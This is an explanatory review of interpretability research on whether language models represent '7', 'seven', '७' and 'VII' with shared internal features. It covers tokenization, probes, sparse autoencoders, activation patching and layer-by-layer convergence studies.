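# Shared features for digits, number words and foreign numerals in transformer language models

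## What it means for "7", "seven" and "VII" to share a feature

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Numbers appear in these texts as Hindu-Arabic digits (7), number words in English or another language (seven, siete), Roman numerals (VII) and the digits of other scripts (७, in Devanagari). A reader who knows these notations recognizes all of these examples as the same quantity. A language model might also turn them all into one internal representation of seven, or it might process each notation separately and still give correct answers. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, have investigated this mostly in open models of about 0.1 to 32 billion parameters, whose internal states anyone can record and edit.

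If a model correctly completes 2 + 5, two plus five, and II + V, it may have converted 2, two and II into a common internal state and run a single addition procedure on it. It may equally have a procedure for digits and, for the words, little more than an association learned from phrases like "two plus five is seven" in its training text. Both explanations fit the three correct answers, and testing more sums of the same kind would not settle which is right.

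Psychologists asked whether people represent digits and number words in the same way long before researchers asked this about language models. McCloskey, Caramazza and Basili (1985), in *Cognitive Mechanisms in Number Processing and Calculation*, built a model of number processing from the impairments of brain-damaged patients. McCloskey (1992), in *Cognitive mechanisms in numerical processing*, describes the mind as converting both digits and words into one abstract code and doing arithmetic on it. The code lists basic quantities and their powers of ten, so 5030 becomes five thousands and three tens. The rival triple-code model, which Stanislas Dehaene introduced in 1992, has separate codes for strings of digits, number words and magnitude. Dehaene (2002) describes magnitudes as distributions of activation that overlap more when two quantities are more similar. According to the review *The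 cognitive processing of numerical bases*, the three codes connect directly, so a person can turn "15" into "fifteen" without representing the quantity.

### What happens to a number inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, the units of text it reads. A number may take up one token or several. Each token position gets a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies Gemma4-12B-it, which has 48 layers and uses vectors with 3,840 entries.

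A layer does not replace the vector. It reads it, computes something, and adds the result back. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

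where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after that layer. The attention term is a sum over several attention heads, and their main job is to move information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position by itself. It expands the vector into a larger set of units, the MLP neurons, passes each through a simple nonlinear function, and writes a combination of them back into the stream.

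A model given the prompt "2 + 5 =" predicts the answer at the last position, so attention heads have to move information about the 2 and the 5 there from earlier positions. After the final transformer layer, an output layer compares the last position's vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the best match is the most likely next token. The set of heads and neurons that carry out a task like this is called a circuit. The model may use the same circuit for "Two plus five equals" or a different one.

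Single neurons make poor units of study because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations, or small sets of directions, that represent one property of the input. The dot product of an activation vector with a feature's direction measures how strongly the feature is present. For a number, size might lie along one direction, with larger numbers further out. The last digit might instead take two directions, which hold $\cos(2\pi n/10)$ and $\sin(2\pi n/10)$. This feature is periodic, so 7, 17 and 27 map to the same point. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that works may not be the only way the model represents the property, and this applies to every result of this kind.

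### Three senses of sharing

Because "7" and "seven" both end up as vectors in the same residual stream, one can ask whether they use the same directions in it. Suppose that at some layer the value $n$ has a short list of coordinates $z(n)$, and that the activations look roughly like this:

$$h_{\text{digits}}(n) \approx c_{\text{digits}} + A_{\text{digits}}\,z(n), \qquad h_{\text{words}}(n) \approx c_{\text{words}} + A_{\text{words}}\,z(n).$$

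The columns of each matrix $A$ are the axes that encode a number's value in that notation, and $c$ is whatever is the same for every number in the notation, such as a mark that the token is a word.

If the two matrices are equal, the notations have *shared directions*. Going from "two" to "five" then changes the activation by the same vector as going from "2" to "5".

If the matrices differ but the coordinates $z(n)$ are the same, the notations have a *shared geometry* in different axes. Relative to the other distances, "two" is as far from "five" as "2" is from "5", but the words and digits are oriented differently, so aligning them takes a rotation and perhaps a change of scale. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, argue that what language models share across notations is mostly the relations between numbers rather than their positions.

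The likeness may also come only from a *shared output*. If a model is about to print the token "7" after all three sums, the vector at the last position has to match the output layer's vector for "7" each time. The three states will resemble each other however the network reached them, so the resemblance is not evidence of an inner concept of seven. Juan and colleagues drew these distinctions to compare sums in text with sums in pictures, and addition with subtraction, but the same distinctions apply to notations.

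The three senses of sharing a feature lead to different predictions. A probe is a small model that researchers fit to predict a number from the activations. In an intervention, researchers edit the activations and check whether the language model's answer changes.

| Finding | Probe trained on digits, tested on words | Edit learned on digits, applied to words |
|---|---|---|
| Shared directions | Reads the value, apart from a possible constant error | Changes the answer much as it does for digits |
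| Shared geometry, different axes | Fails, or works poorly, until a rotation lines up the axes | Fails, or works poorly, until the same rotation turns the edit |
| Shared output only | Works late in the network, where the answer is about to appear | Changes the next token, but no common number structure remains without the output directions |

The constant error in the table can be large enough to mislead. If the difference between $c_{\text{words}}$ and $c_{\text{digits}}$ points partly along the probe's direction, the probe may read "three" as 5 and "four" as 6. Its exact accuracy is then zero, even though the axes are identical and the probe orders the numbers perfectly. Edits can avoid this error by adding the difference between two activations in the same notation, which cancels $c$. Juan and colleagues use such differences for this reason.

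Common measures of similarity do not distinguish shared directions from shared geometry. Representational similarity analysis, for instance, computes the distances between the representations of all pairs of numbers in each notation, then correlates the two sets of distances. Rotating one notation's representations leaves these distances unchanged, so the score is the same whether or not the axes align. The score also cannot rule out the shared-output explanation.

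The alignment can also be too flexible. In a space of thousands of dimensions, an unrestricted linear map can normally carry the points for nine numbers onto any other nine points, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the two sets share any structure. A rotation with one overall scale has far less freedom because it preserves the ratios between distances. Even so, a good fit is convincing only if the rotation also works for numbers that researchers left out when they fitted it.

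To rule out the shared output as the explanation, one can look at the operands, several tokens before any answer is due, or use prompts whose answers differ in notation (VII after the Roman sum, 7 after the digits). Juan and colleagues use a more direct method, which starts by subtracting the mean from the output layer's vectors for the digits 0 to 9. The ten resulting vectors sum to zero, so they span at most nine dimensions. Any number structure that remains after removing those dimensions cannot come from the digit the model is about to print.

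### Probes, sparse autoencoders and patching

To train a probe, researchers run many prompts through the model, record the activation at a chosen layer and token, and fit a formula such as $\hat n = w \cdot h + b$ that predicts the number from it, without changing the model. They measure cross-notation transfer by testing the probe on a notation it wasn't trained on. Repeating this at every layer shows where the notations begin to share a representation, if they do. A high score shows that the information is present and easy to read, but not that the model uses it, because a direction can track the number even if no later head or neuron reads it. A probe with many parameters may also learn the task itself, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) explains, in which case its score reflects the probe's own ability. Researchers often take a low score to mean that the property is absent,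 as the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes, but a digit probe may fail on words only because the model encodes their values along different axes. Training a second probe directly on the words will show whether the value is there.

A probe finds only what its maker decided to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without such a list. It is a separate network that rewrites each activation $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In one common form,

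$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

TopK sets all but the $K$ largest values to zero, ReLU sets negative ones to zero, and training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by collecting the texts on which its entry in $z$ is large, and a feature that is active on "7", "seven" and "VII", and on little else, would be a good candidate for a shared one. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend SAEs as a way to discover concepts that nobody specified beforehand. Simpler methods have done better in large tests at detecting a concept already in mind. Barez and colleagues count features that split, and features that change from one training run to the next, among the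 known failures. SAEs could also miss geometry that notations share. Each feature has one fixed direction, so two notations with the same geometry in rotated axes would show up as two unrelated groups of features. Even when a feature is active on both notations, this is only a correlation until someone changes the feature and checks the effect on the output.

Activation patching makes such a change. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, researchers pick two similar prompts that lead to different answers, run the model on one and save its activations, then run it on the other while overwriting a chosen activation with the saved one. With "two plus five equals" as the source and "two plus four equals" as the destination, they might copy the vector at "five" over the vector at "four" in layer 10. If the answer moves from six towards seven,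 that vector carried the difference. *PatchLens* (2026) counts three runs, including an unedited run on the destination prompt for comparison. Researchers then repeat the copy across layers, positions, heads or single neurons. In large models, they often use attribution patching, a faster gradient-based approximation.

Copying an activation from a prompt where the model behaves as wanted into one where it does not tests whether that activation is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is *necessary*. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the 5, corrupting just one of them changes nothing, so a test of necessity alone would miss both.

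Between notations, patching takes some care to interpret. Someone could copy the vector at "V" in II + V over the vector at "4" in 2 + 4, and find that the model now answers 7. This would show that the later layers can work with a Roman five in a digit sum. It would not show that the two notations use the same directions, since the copy brings the whole vector along, including anything that marks it as Roman. A narrower edit can test the directions themselves. Juan and colleagues learn a small set of axes $R$ and exchange only the coordinates along them,

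$$h_b' = h_b + R\,(R^\top h_d - R^\top h_b),$$

where $h_b$ is the activation that they edit and $h_d$ comes from a prompt with another answer. Applied to notations, the test would be to learn $R$ on digits and use it on words, with both activations taken from word prompts. Only the axes then cross from one notation to the other.

Patching gives the strongest evidence of the three that a model uses a feature, but it traces only the differences between the two prompts. If they differ in both notation and value, the result mixes the effects of both. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the results hold only for the kinds of prompt tested. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, that the conclusion can also depend on how success is measured and how the second prompt is chosen.

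### A change of notation is not a change of problem format

"2 + 5 =", "Ana has 2 apples and buys 5 more" and "print(2 + 5)" are the same problem in three formats, all with the numbers written as digits. "2 + 5" and "II + V" differ only in notation. "Two plus five" also changes the operator from a sign to a word, so "two + five" would be a cleaner comparison with "2 + 5".

Whether a test changes the format or the notation affects what its result is evidence for. When the format changes and the notation does not, the token "2" normally enters the network as the same vector each time, which already makes the activations somewhat alike. "2" and "two" are different tokens with different starting vectors, so any likeness between them has to come from training. A circuit that handles digits in equations and in word problems may therefore play no part in handling "two". Juan and colleagues' experiments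 vary neither notation nor wording in this sense, because their pictures show the same digits as their text.

Hu and colleagues vary both the notation and the format of the problem. They put the numbers 1 to 9, as digits and as English words, into sentences about quantities, comparisons, arithmetic, order and properties such as being odd. Most of their measurements compare one task with another using only digits, which tests the effect of format. Their evidence on notation comes from the smaller number of comparisons between a digit and its word, such as "3" and "three".

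## How each notation enters the model, and how accuracy falls with rare ones

"3" and "three" are convenient to compare because each is usually a single token. Larger numbers and rarer notations are usually split into several. Depending on the model, 923 is one token or three, "nine hundred and twenty-three" is at least five, and the single Devanagari character ७ may be three, none of which means seven by itself. The model has to combine these tokens into a number before two notations can share a representation of it.

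### From characters to tokens

Most tokenizers are built with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts with very small units, merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Common strings such as "seven" normally end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. Many current tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so they can encode text in any script (*BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, 2026).

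For digits, developers often impose a rule of their own. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that newer Llama models and the latest open GPT models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. Qwen models split every number into single digits, and *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) finds that Qwen3.8 still does. The rule can change within a family: *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) lists Llama 2 and Phi-3 with single-digit tokens, but Llama 3 and Phi-4 with multi-digit ones. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) gives these token counts, in which Mistral and Phi spend one extra token on a leading space:

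| Number | Llama 3 | Gemma and Qwen | Mistral and Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 99 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Even Llama 3 needs several tokens for numbers above 999. According to *IGC* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234 becomes 123 and 4, and 12345 becomes 123 and 45. The token 123 therefore contributes 1,230 to the first number and 12,300 to the second. Writing the number with a comma prevents this. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) shows tokenizer output for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 in which 4,359 becomes 4, a comma and 359, so the groups line up with the thousands.

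Number words go through ordinary BPE, which has no information about what their parts mean. A reader of German would divide "dreiundzwanzig" (23) into "drei" (three), "und" (and) and "zwanzig" (twenty), but a tokenizer relies on letter statistics and may cut it elsewhere. *Annotating and Inferring Compositional Structures in Numeral Systems Across Languages* (2025) compares the output of three tokenization algorithms with hand-marked boundaries in number words, starting from doubt that the algorithms' pieces follow a language's own word structure.

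Other scripts can break up even further. UTF-8, the usual text encoding, uses three bytes for each Devanagari character. The digit ७, for example, is E0 A5 AD in hexadecimal. All ten Devanagari digits begin with E0 A5 and differ only in the last byte, which runs from A6 for zero to AF for nine. If the tokenizer never learned to merge these bytes, each digit takes three tokens. The last byte alone does not identify the digit, because other characters end in it too. *Paramanu* (2024) shows the Llama 2 tokenizer splitting the Bengali letter ভ into E0, A6 and AD, the same final byte as ७.

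How often text falls back to bytes depends on the script and the tokenizer. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* measured three tokenizers on public text in 33 languages and found that these leftover bytes make up from 0.003% to 45% of all tokens. In Arabic text, the share was 0.14% with MiniMax's tokenizer and 22.5% with another. Two of the three tokenizers fell back to bytes on every Lao and Burmese character.

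### Why the value has to come together first

In these language models, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. If a model splits 923 into digits, the vector at "9" cannot encode whether the digit means nine, ninety or nine hundred. All three digits are available only at "3", and attention heads must move information about the 9 and the 2, including their places in the number, to that position. Llama 3 has a single stored vector for 923, which can carry information about the whole value before the first layer.

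The same applies to words. At the last token of "twenty-three", the model starts with little more than "three". If a digit probe reads 3 there in an early layer, that is not evidence against a shared feature for 23, because the model has not yet combined the parts. A fair comparison between notations needs the last token of each number and a layer deep enough that the model has combined them.

Tokenization also changes what a probe can find within one notation. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) probed models for the digits of a three-digit sum just before they produced its first token. In Llama 3, which outputs all three digits at once, the probes recovered every digit well. In Gemma and Mistral, which output one digit at a time, the probes recovered only the hundreds digit well, and accuracy on the units digit stayed below 0.24 in every layer. Researchers often avoid such complications by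 choosing models that give each number one token. *All for One* (2025), a study of mental arithmetic, names relying on such models as its biggest limitation, because its method works on Llama, Pythia and GPT-J but would need extending for Qwen and Gemma. Results from single-token models may therefore reflect an unusually easy case.

### Digit strings as text and as quantities

A single token does not guarantee that the model treats a number only as a quantity. The string 911 can be a count or a telephone number, and the training text contains both uses. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then tried to predict the ratings from two distances. Edit distance counts the single-character changes that turn one string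 into the other. Their numerical distance is, apart from a tiny constant that handles zero,

$$d(x,y) = 1 - e^{-|\log x - \log y|} = 1 - \frac{\min(x,y)}{\max(x,y)}.$$

Edit distance and numerical distance can give very different results. The number 785 is one edit from 685 and two from 791, but its numerical distance is about 0.13 from 685 and less than 0.01 from 791.

On average across the models, the two distances together explained 73% of the variance in the ratings. Numerical distance alone explained 61% and edit distance alone 21%. These shares overlap because numbers with similar values often share leading digits. The balance between the two distances depended on context. When the prompt wrapped each number in int(), which programmers use to mark an integer, edit distance explained only 16%. With str(), which marks a piece of text, edit distance explained 31% and numerical distance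 41%.

When the numbers were in base 10, numerical distance explained about 78% of Llama-3.1-70B's ratings and edit distance 11%. For the same numbers in the less familiar base 4, the figures were 34% and 37%. GPT-4o shifted in the same direction, though it already relied more on spelling in base 10. Models seem to rely more on what the strings look like when they have had little training on a notation.

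Marjieh and colleagues looked for both numerical distance and edit distance inside Llama-3.1-8B, the one model whose activations they examined. They trained linear probes at the last token of the prompt. In layer 25 of 32, the probe for numerical distance correlated at 0.92 with the true numerical distance and at 0.39 with edit distance. The probe for edit distance correlated at 0.65 with the true edit distance and at 0.53 with numerical distance. Both kinds of information are therefore present, but the probes read a relation between two numbers just before the model answers a question about that relation, so they do not show where the model holds the value of either number.

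The mixture also affected a practical task, in which Marjieh and colleagues asked the models which of two test tubes was closer to a target concentration, such as 685 or 791 for a target of 785. Llama-3.1-8B picked the tube whose number was spelled more like the target 37% of the time for three-digit numbers and 47% for five-digit ones, against 0.02% and 0.41% for GPT-4o. The researchers chose the range 0 to 999 because, they say, all six models have one token per number there. That is doubtful for Mixtral, since *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* lists the Mistral family with single-digit tokens. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, start from the related observation that models' numerical errors are often scattered across the digits of an answer instead of clustered around its value.

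"785" therefore carries spelling information that "seven hundred and eighty-five" cannot share, so their activations will differ even if both lead to the same representation of quantity.

### Arithmetic in twenty other scripts

Reddy and colleagues ran the broadest test of how well models handle unfamiliar digits. They wrote the same 336 arithmetic expressions, with integers and decimals of one to eight digits, in Hindu-Arabic digits and in 20 other scripts. They tested four large models from 2024 and 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B) and five small ones with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

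Digits in some scripts are far more common in training data than others. In samples from four large training corpora, 72.4% of digits were Hindu-Arabic, 12.2% Perso-Arabic and 9.1% Devanagari. Bengali made up 1.4%, and every other script less than 1%. Balinese, Javanese and Osmanya digits did not appear at a measurable rate.

The large models still mostly recognised the digits. They averaged 94 to 96% when asked to name the script. When asked to rewrite a number in Hindu-Arabic digits, Claude averaged 92%, GPT-4o and Gemini 89%, and Llama 77%. All four rewrote every Devanagari, Bengali and Thai number correctly. Osmanya, a script for Somali, was the hardest, and several models mistook it for Osage, an unrelated North American script. Results on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.70, but there were exceptions. For example, Llama-3.3-70B named the Adlam and Myanmar scripts correctly every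 time but failed to convert any numbers from either.

Models did much worse at arithmetic. When only the digits changed and the instructions and operator word stayed in English, average accuracy in the other scripts fell by about 66 to 87%, depending on the model. Telling the model which script was used did not noticeably improve accuracy. Writing the operator word in a language that uses the script did, and the biggest gain came from a prompt in that language with a list matching each digit to its Hindu-Arabic equivalent.

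To separate these influences, Reddy and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with random effects for the model and the problem. In simplified form, the probability $p$ of a correct answer follows

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.276 - 0.198\,t + \beta_{\text{script}} + \beta_{\text{prompt}} + \cdots,$$

where $t$ is the number of tokens per digit. The remaining terms cover the operation, the number of digits, and the differences between models and problems. One extra token per digit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{-0.198}$, or about 0.82. A digit that takes three tokens instead of one lowers the odds by about a third.

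The script itself matters far more than the number of tokens per digit. With tokens per digit held constant, the coefficient is −1.287 for Perso-Arabic, −1.995 for Devanagari and −3.544 for Chinese. For Devanagari, this means the odds are about a seventh of those for Hindu-Arabic digits. Splitting digits into bytes is therefore only a small part of the problem. Rarity in the training text is the obvious candidate for the rest, and the two most common foreign scripts have the smallest penalties. The other scripts follow this pattern less closely. Kannada digits, for example, are much rarer than Bengali ones but have a slightly smaller penalty.

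Compared with the prompt that uses an English operator, the prompt with the digit list has a coefficient of 0.581, meaning the odds of a correct answer are about 79% higher. Part of that gain comes from translating the instructions. A translated prompt without the list has a coefficient of 0.238, so the list itself adds about 0.34. Even the full 0.581 offsets less than a third of the Devanagari penalty. The regression omits Gemini, whose accuracy was too low to fit, and five scripts on which the models often scored zero, so it describes the easier part of the data.

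Reddy and colleagues suggest that splitting numbers into single digits may contribute to Gemini's poor results, though they do not think it fully explains them. But *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens led to better arithmetic. Qwen3-4B, which also splits numbers into digits, scored highest among the small models in Reddy and colleagues' own tests of number formats.

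Most of the small models rarely named the script correctly. Qwen3-4B averaged 1% accuracy, Bloomz-7B 2% and Olmo-3-7B 11%, while Gemma-3-4B reached 38% and Llama-3.1-8B 62%. Their averages for converting numbers were similar or lower. Llama-3.1-8B's scores on the two tasks are identical for each of the 20 scripts, which is odd and makes its figures less certain. Interpretability researchers mostly study models of this size. If one of them has no shared feature for "7" and "७", the reason may simply be that it never learned "७".

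### What these scores imply about internal features

The model had to write its answer in the same script as the question, so it could have read १७ as 17, added correctly, and then failed to produce the right Devanagari characters. The drop in arithmetic accuracy therefore does not establish that the foreign digits never reach the model's usual number representation.

A second experiment by Reddy and colleagues suggests that models can have trouble writing an answer in the required format. The researchers kept Hindu-Arabic digits and changed only the punctuation, for example from 922,436.38 to 922.436,38. When they accepted answers in any format, most of the large models did nearly as well as usual, though Gemini was again an exception. Requiring the answer in the question's own format lowered accuracy (coefficient −0.793), and adding two worked examples more than restored it (1.694). The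 researchers conclude that the models often could do the calculation but lacked guidance on how to write the result. Nobody has run the matching test for scripts, which would use the same problems with foreign digits in the question and Hindu-Arabic digits in the answer.

Good conversion doesn't prove that a shared feature exists, either. A model can rewrite १७२९ as 1729 one character at a time without representing the quantity. The list of matching digits may help by letting the model convert first and then calculate in a more familiar notation. A large model that reads Devanagari perfectly but calculates badly with it might have a lookup table for the digits that isn't connected to its arithmetic, or a connection that works only when the surrounding text is in Hindi. Telling these apart requires the activations, which are not public for three of the four large models.

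### Composing values from number words

Number words can't be converted to digits one character at a time. Neither can the Chinese numerals in Reddy and colleagues' examples, which write 3,826,995 as 三百八十二万六千九百九十五 (three hundred eighty-two ten-thousands, six thousand, nine hundred, ninety-five). A model has to multiply and add to read these numerals, as it does for English number words. Chinese had the largest penalty of any script in the regression. Claude converted all of the Chinese numbers to digits, but Gemini converted 37% and Llama-3.3-70B 20%.

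Languages combine these parts in different ways. Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, give the example of 29, which is 20 + 9 in French (*vingt-neuf*), 30 − 1 in Bengali (*untirīsh*) and 2 × 12 + 5 in Birom, a Nigerian language. None of these expressions contains a word for "times", and most also leave out "plus".

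*Probing for Multilingual Numerical Understanding in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Johnson, Mak and colleagues, 2020) tested the earlier models BERT, DistilBERT and XLM on number words in English, Japanese, Danish and French. The models' embeddings held enough information to tell whether a number phrase was grammatical, but generally not enough to tell which of two numbers was larger.

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested whether newer models can work out the unstated arithmetic operations in an unfamiliar language's number words. They took ten number puzzles from linguistics competitions for school students and replaced the words with invented ones, so the models could not rely on having seen the language before. In a puzzle based on Drehu, a language of New Caledonia, one line reads "masaad pagig nge masaad opbob = 31", which means (1 × 20) + 1 + 10. In other versions, the researchers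 wrote out the operations, either with the usual + and × or with unfamiliar symbols and words.

OpenAI's o1-mini solved essentially all the puzzles when they included + and × signs, and a small DeepSeek reasoning model also improved markedly. Neither was reliable without the signs, and unfamiliar operator symbols or words did not reliably help. In the version with invented number words, an invented word for "plus" even made o1-mini do worse, perhaps because it looked like another number. In simpler tests, GPT-4 and o1-mini could handle reversed word order, subtraction and, with few exceptions, unusual number bases when each came up alone, which ruled out some other explanations for the failures. The models struggled to recognise that two words side by side stood for a sum or a product.

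This result quickly became outdated. Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, invented six systems of number names. The simplest had words only for 1 to 9, 10, 100 and 1,000. Others had irregular words for the tens, put the units before the tens as German does, or changed the order of multipliers. They gave a model the names of 1 to 30 and a small selection of larger numbers, then asked it to name 500 others below a million. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did very badly on three of the six systems when asked to reason out the rules, and got almost no numbers completely right when asked to write a program for them.

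Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, made no errors on four of the languages. Its remaining mistakes led the researchers to find a bug in their reference answers, and they judge its performance perfect. A large model can thus learn the structure of an unfamiliar number system from a few dozen examples. Li and Sproat note that, unlike a child learning to count, the model had presumably already read grammars of many real number systems.

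Bhattacharya and colleagues' models converted words to values, while Li and Sproat's converted digits to words, so the two experiments are not direct opposites. Both teams looked only at the models' answers, and answers alone cannot show whether Opus 4.8 first turns 163,080 into an internal quantity or translates each group of digits by rule. Familiar words such as "twenty-three" appear so often in training that a model may not need to compose their values from the parts.

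### Roman numerals

Roman numerals combine several of these difficulties. They are written with letters whose values are usually added, so VII is 5 + 1 + 1. But a smaller symbol before a larger one is subtracted, so I adds one in XI and subtracts one in IX. If I and X are separate tokens, the vector at the I in IX cannot yet encode whether to add or subtract, because the X comes later, so the model has to determine this at the X.

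Common numerals may avoid this problem because they have their own tokens. The vocabulary of GPT-2 Small, for instance, includes II, III, ii and iii, with separate tokens for "ii" with and without a leading space. A tokenizer will probably split long numerals such as XXXVIII into groups of letters because they are rare. Single-letter numerals are also ambiguous, since "I" is the English pronoun, and V and X appear in names, abbreviations and equations. The token is the same in each case, so the model has to use context to identify the X in "Chapter X" as a ten.

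Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) ran what appears to be the only substantial internal test of Roman numerals. They were studying successor heads, which are attention heads that turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They learned a map on token representations without using any Roman numerals, and it still recovered most of the numerals from II to XII. I, V and X came out as letters of the alphabet instead, which fits their ambiguity. A probe trained on digits also got V, X and XV wrong.

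This is some evidence that the less ambiguous Roman numerals share directions with other ordered tokens. However, these directions may represent only position in a sequence, which non-quantities such as "Tuesday" also have. The connection was also weak when the researchers tested whether the model itself could use it, with only 12.5% of the results for Roman numerals correct after the successor head. They also report that the successor heads in Llama-7B generalised poorly.

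Sparse autoencoders have revealed features for Roman numerals, but nobody seems to have tested them. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features, lists one from the input to GPT-2 Small's first layer with the machine-written label "Roman numerals, specifically the number 'ii'". The tokens it promotes most are ii and iii, followed by variants with capitals and spaces. Neither "2" nor "two" is among the top ten. The feature responds to the notation and groups two different numbers, whereas a shared feature for two would respond to that number in any notation. This is unsurprising at the input to the first layer, before the model has computed anything. Neuronpedia also lists a feature labelled "Roman numerals and related numerical categorization" after an early layer of Gemma 2 9B, but no experiment shows what it does.

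Reddy and colleagues did not include Roman numerals among their scripts, and there seems to be no internal test that follows up the work on successor heads. It is therefore unknown whether a current model adds II and V with the same features it uses for 2 and 5.

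## At what depth the notations come together

A number's vector changes at every layer, so "7" and "seven" could share a representation halfway through a network and have little in common near its start and end. To test this, researchers repeat one measurement at each layer and plot the result against depth. They measure how similar the activations are, decode middle-layer activations with the output layer, or patch activations one layer at a time.

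### Measuring convergence layer by layer

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A high cosine between "7" and "seven" means little by itself, because the vectors in a layer often have a large part in common that has nothing to do with the input. Suppose each activation is the sum of a common part $m$ and a part $s$ that depends on the number, with $s$ at right angles to $m$ and always of the same length. Then for two inputs $a$ and $b$,

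$$\cos(h_a, h_b) = \frac{|m|^2 + s_a \cdot s_b}{|m|^2 + |s|^2}.$$

If $|m|^2$ is nine times $|s|^2$, two numbers whose own parts are unrelated score 0.9, while a perfect match scores 1. A researcher who saw only the 0.9 might wrongly conclude that the notations had merged.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, therefore ask only whether a matched pair is more similar than a mismatched one:

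$$\cos\big(h_{5+3},\, h_{\text{five plus three}}\big) > \cos\big(h_{5+3},\, h_{\text{forty plus nine}}\big).$$

Subtracting the right side from the left gives a score for each layer. Its sign is easier to interpret than its size. In the example above, the score for a perfect match is only 0.1, and it would shrink further if the common part grew in later layers, even if the match stayed the same.

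The mismatched pairs also have to be hard to tell from the matched ones, because "5+3" and "five plus three" might have similar representations only because they mention the same two numbers. Wu and colleagues had the same problem when they compared sentences with logical formulas, so they used a stricter baseline there. They swapped the two names in the formula for "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", which keeps the words the same but makes the meaning wrong. For numbers, one could compare "12 − 5" with "five minus twelve".

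The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the output layer and applies it to the vector at an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(O\,h_\ell),$$

where $O$ holds the output layer's stored vectors for all tokens. If "three" has a high probability at layer 20, the state there already points towards that word. The method needs no training, but it can describe a state only in terms of tokens. It would miss a direction that stood for three and resembled neither "3" nor "three". It also shows mainly what the model is preparing to write, which may differ from what it has just read.

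Patching also needs a mismatched baseline. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took texts that a model translates well in one language direction and badly in another. They copied the last token's vector from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time, then repeated this with a vector from a successful translation of a different text. The vector has transferred the text's content only if the matching copy helps more than the mismatched one. If both help equally, it has supplied something general, such as the language to write in.

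### Digits and English words in the semantic hub experiments

The claim that digits and number words share representations in a language model's middle layers goes back largely to Wu and colleagues. They took the term "semantic hub" from a neuroscience theory in which one brain region combines information from sight, hearing and language. In their account, early layers map different kinds of input into a shared space, middle layers compute there, and late layers convert the result into the form the text requires. They expected tokens of the model's main training language, usually English, to anchor this space. Their tests covered several languages, arithmetic, code, images and sound, mostly in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

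The arithmetic experiments used equations of the form $a = b + c$ and $a = b \times c$, where $a$ and $b$ have at most two digits and $c$ is a digit from 1 to 9. That makes 846 additions and 277 multiplications, 1,123 in all. The first experiment used only the right-hand side as model input, once in digits ("5+3") and once in English ("five plus three"), and compared every digit expression with every English one. There were 1,123 exact translations, 13,293 other pairs with the same value (such as "5+3" and "two plus six"), and about 1.25 million pairs with different values.

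Exact translations had the highest similarity, which Wu and colleagues expected because the model's stored vectors for "5" and "five" are already close before the first layer. They gave more weight to the pairs with the same value but different numbers, which were still more similar than pairs with different values. After they subtracted the baseline, the advantage of exact translations was largest in the early to middle layers, then fell gradually to almost nothing.

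In the comparison of values, same-value pairs could be more similar than random pairs because their operands are more similar, even if the model hasn't worked out the sum. For example, "three plus five" counts as a same-value partner for "5+3", although it contains the same numbers in reverse order. More generally, two sums that equal 8 both have small operands, while a random partner may contain a number in the nineties. A fairer baseline would use expressions with different values but equally similar operands, such as "5+3" and "two plus five".

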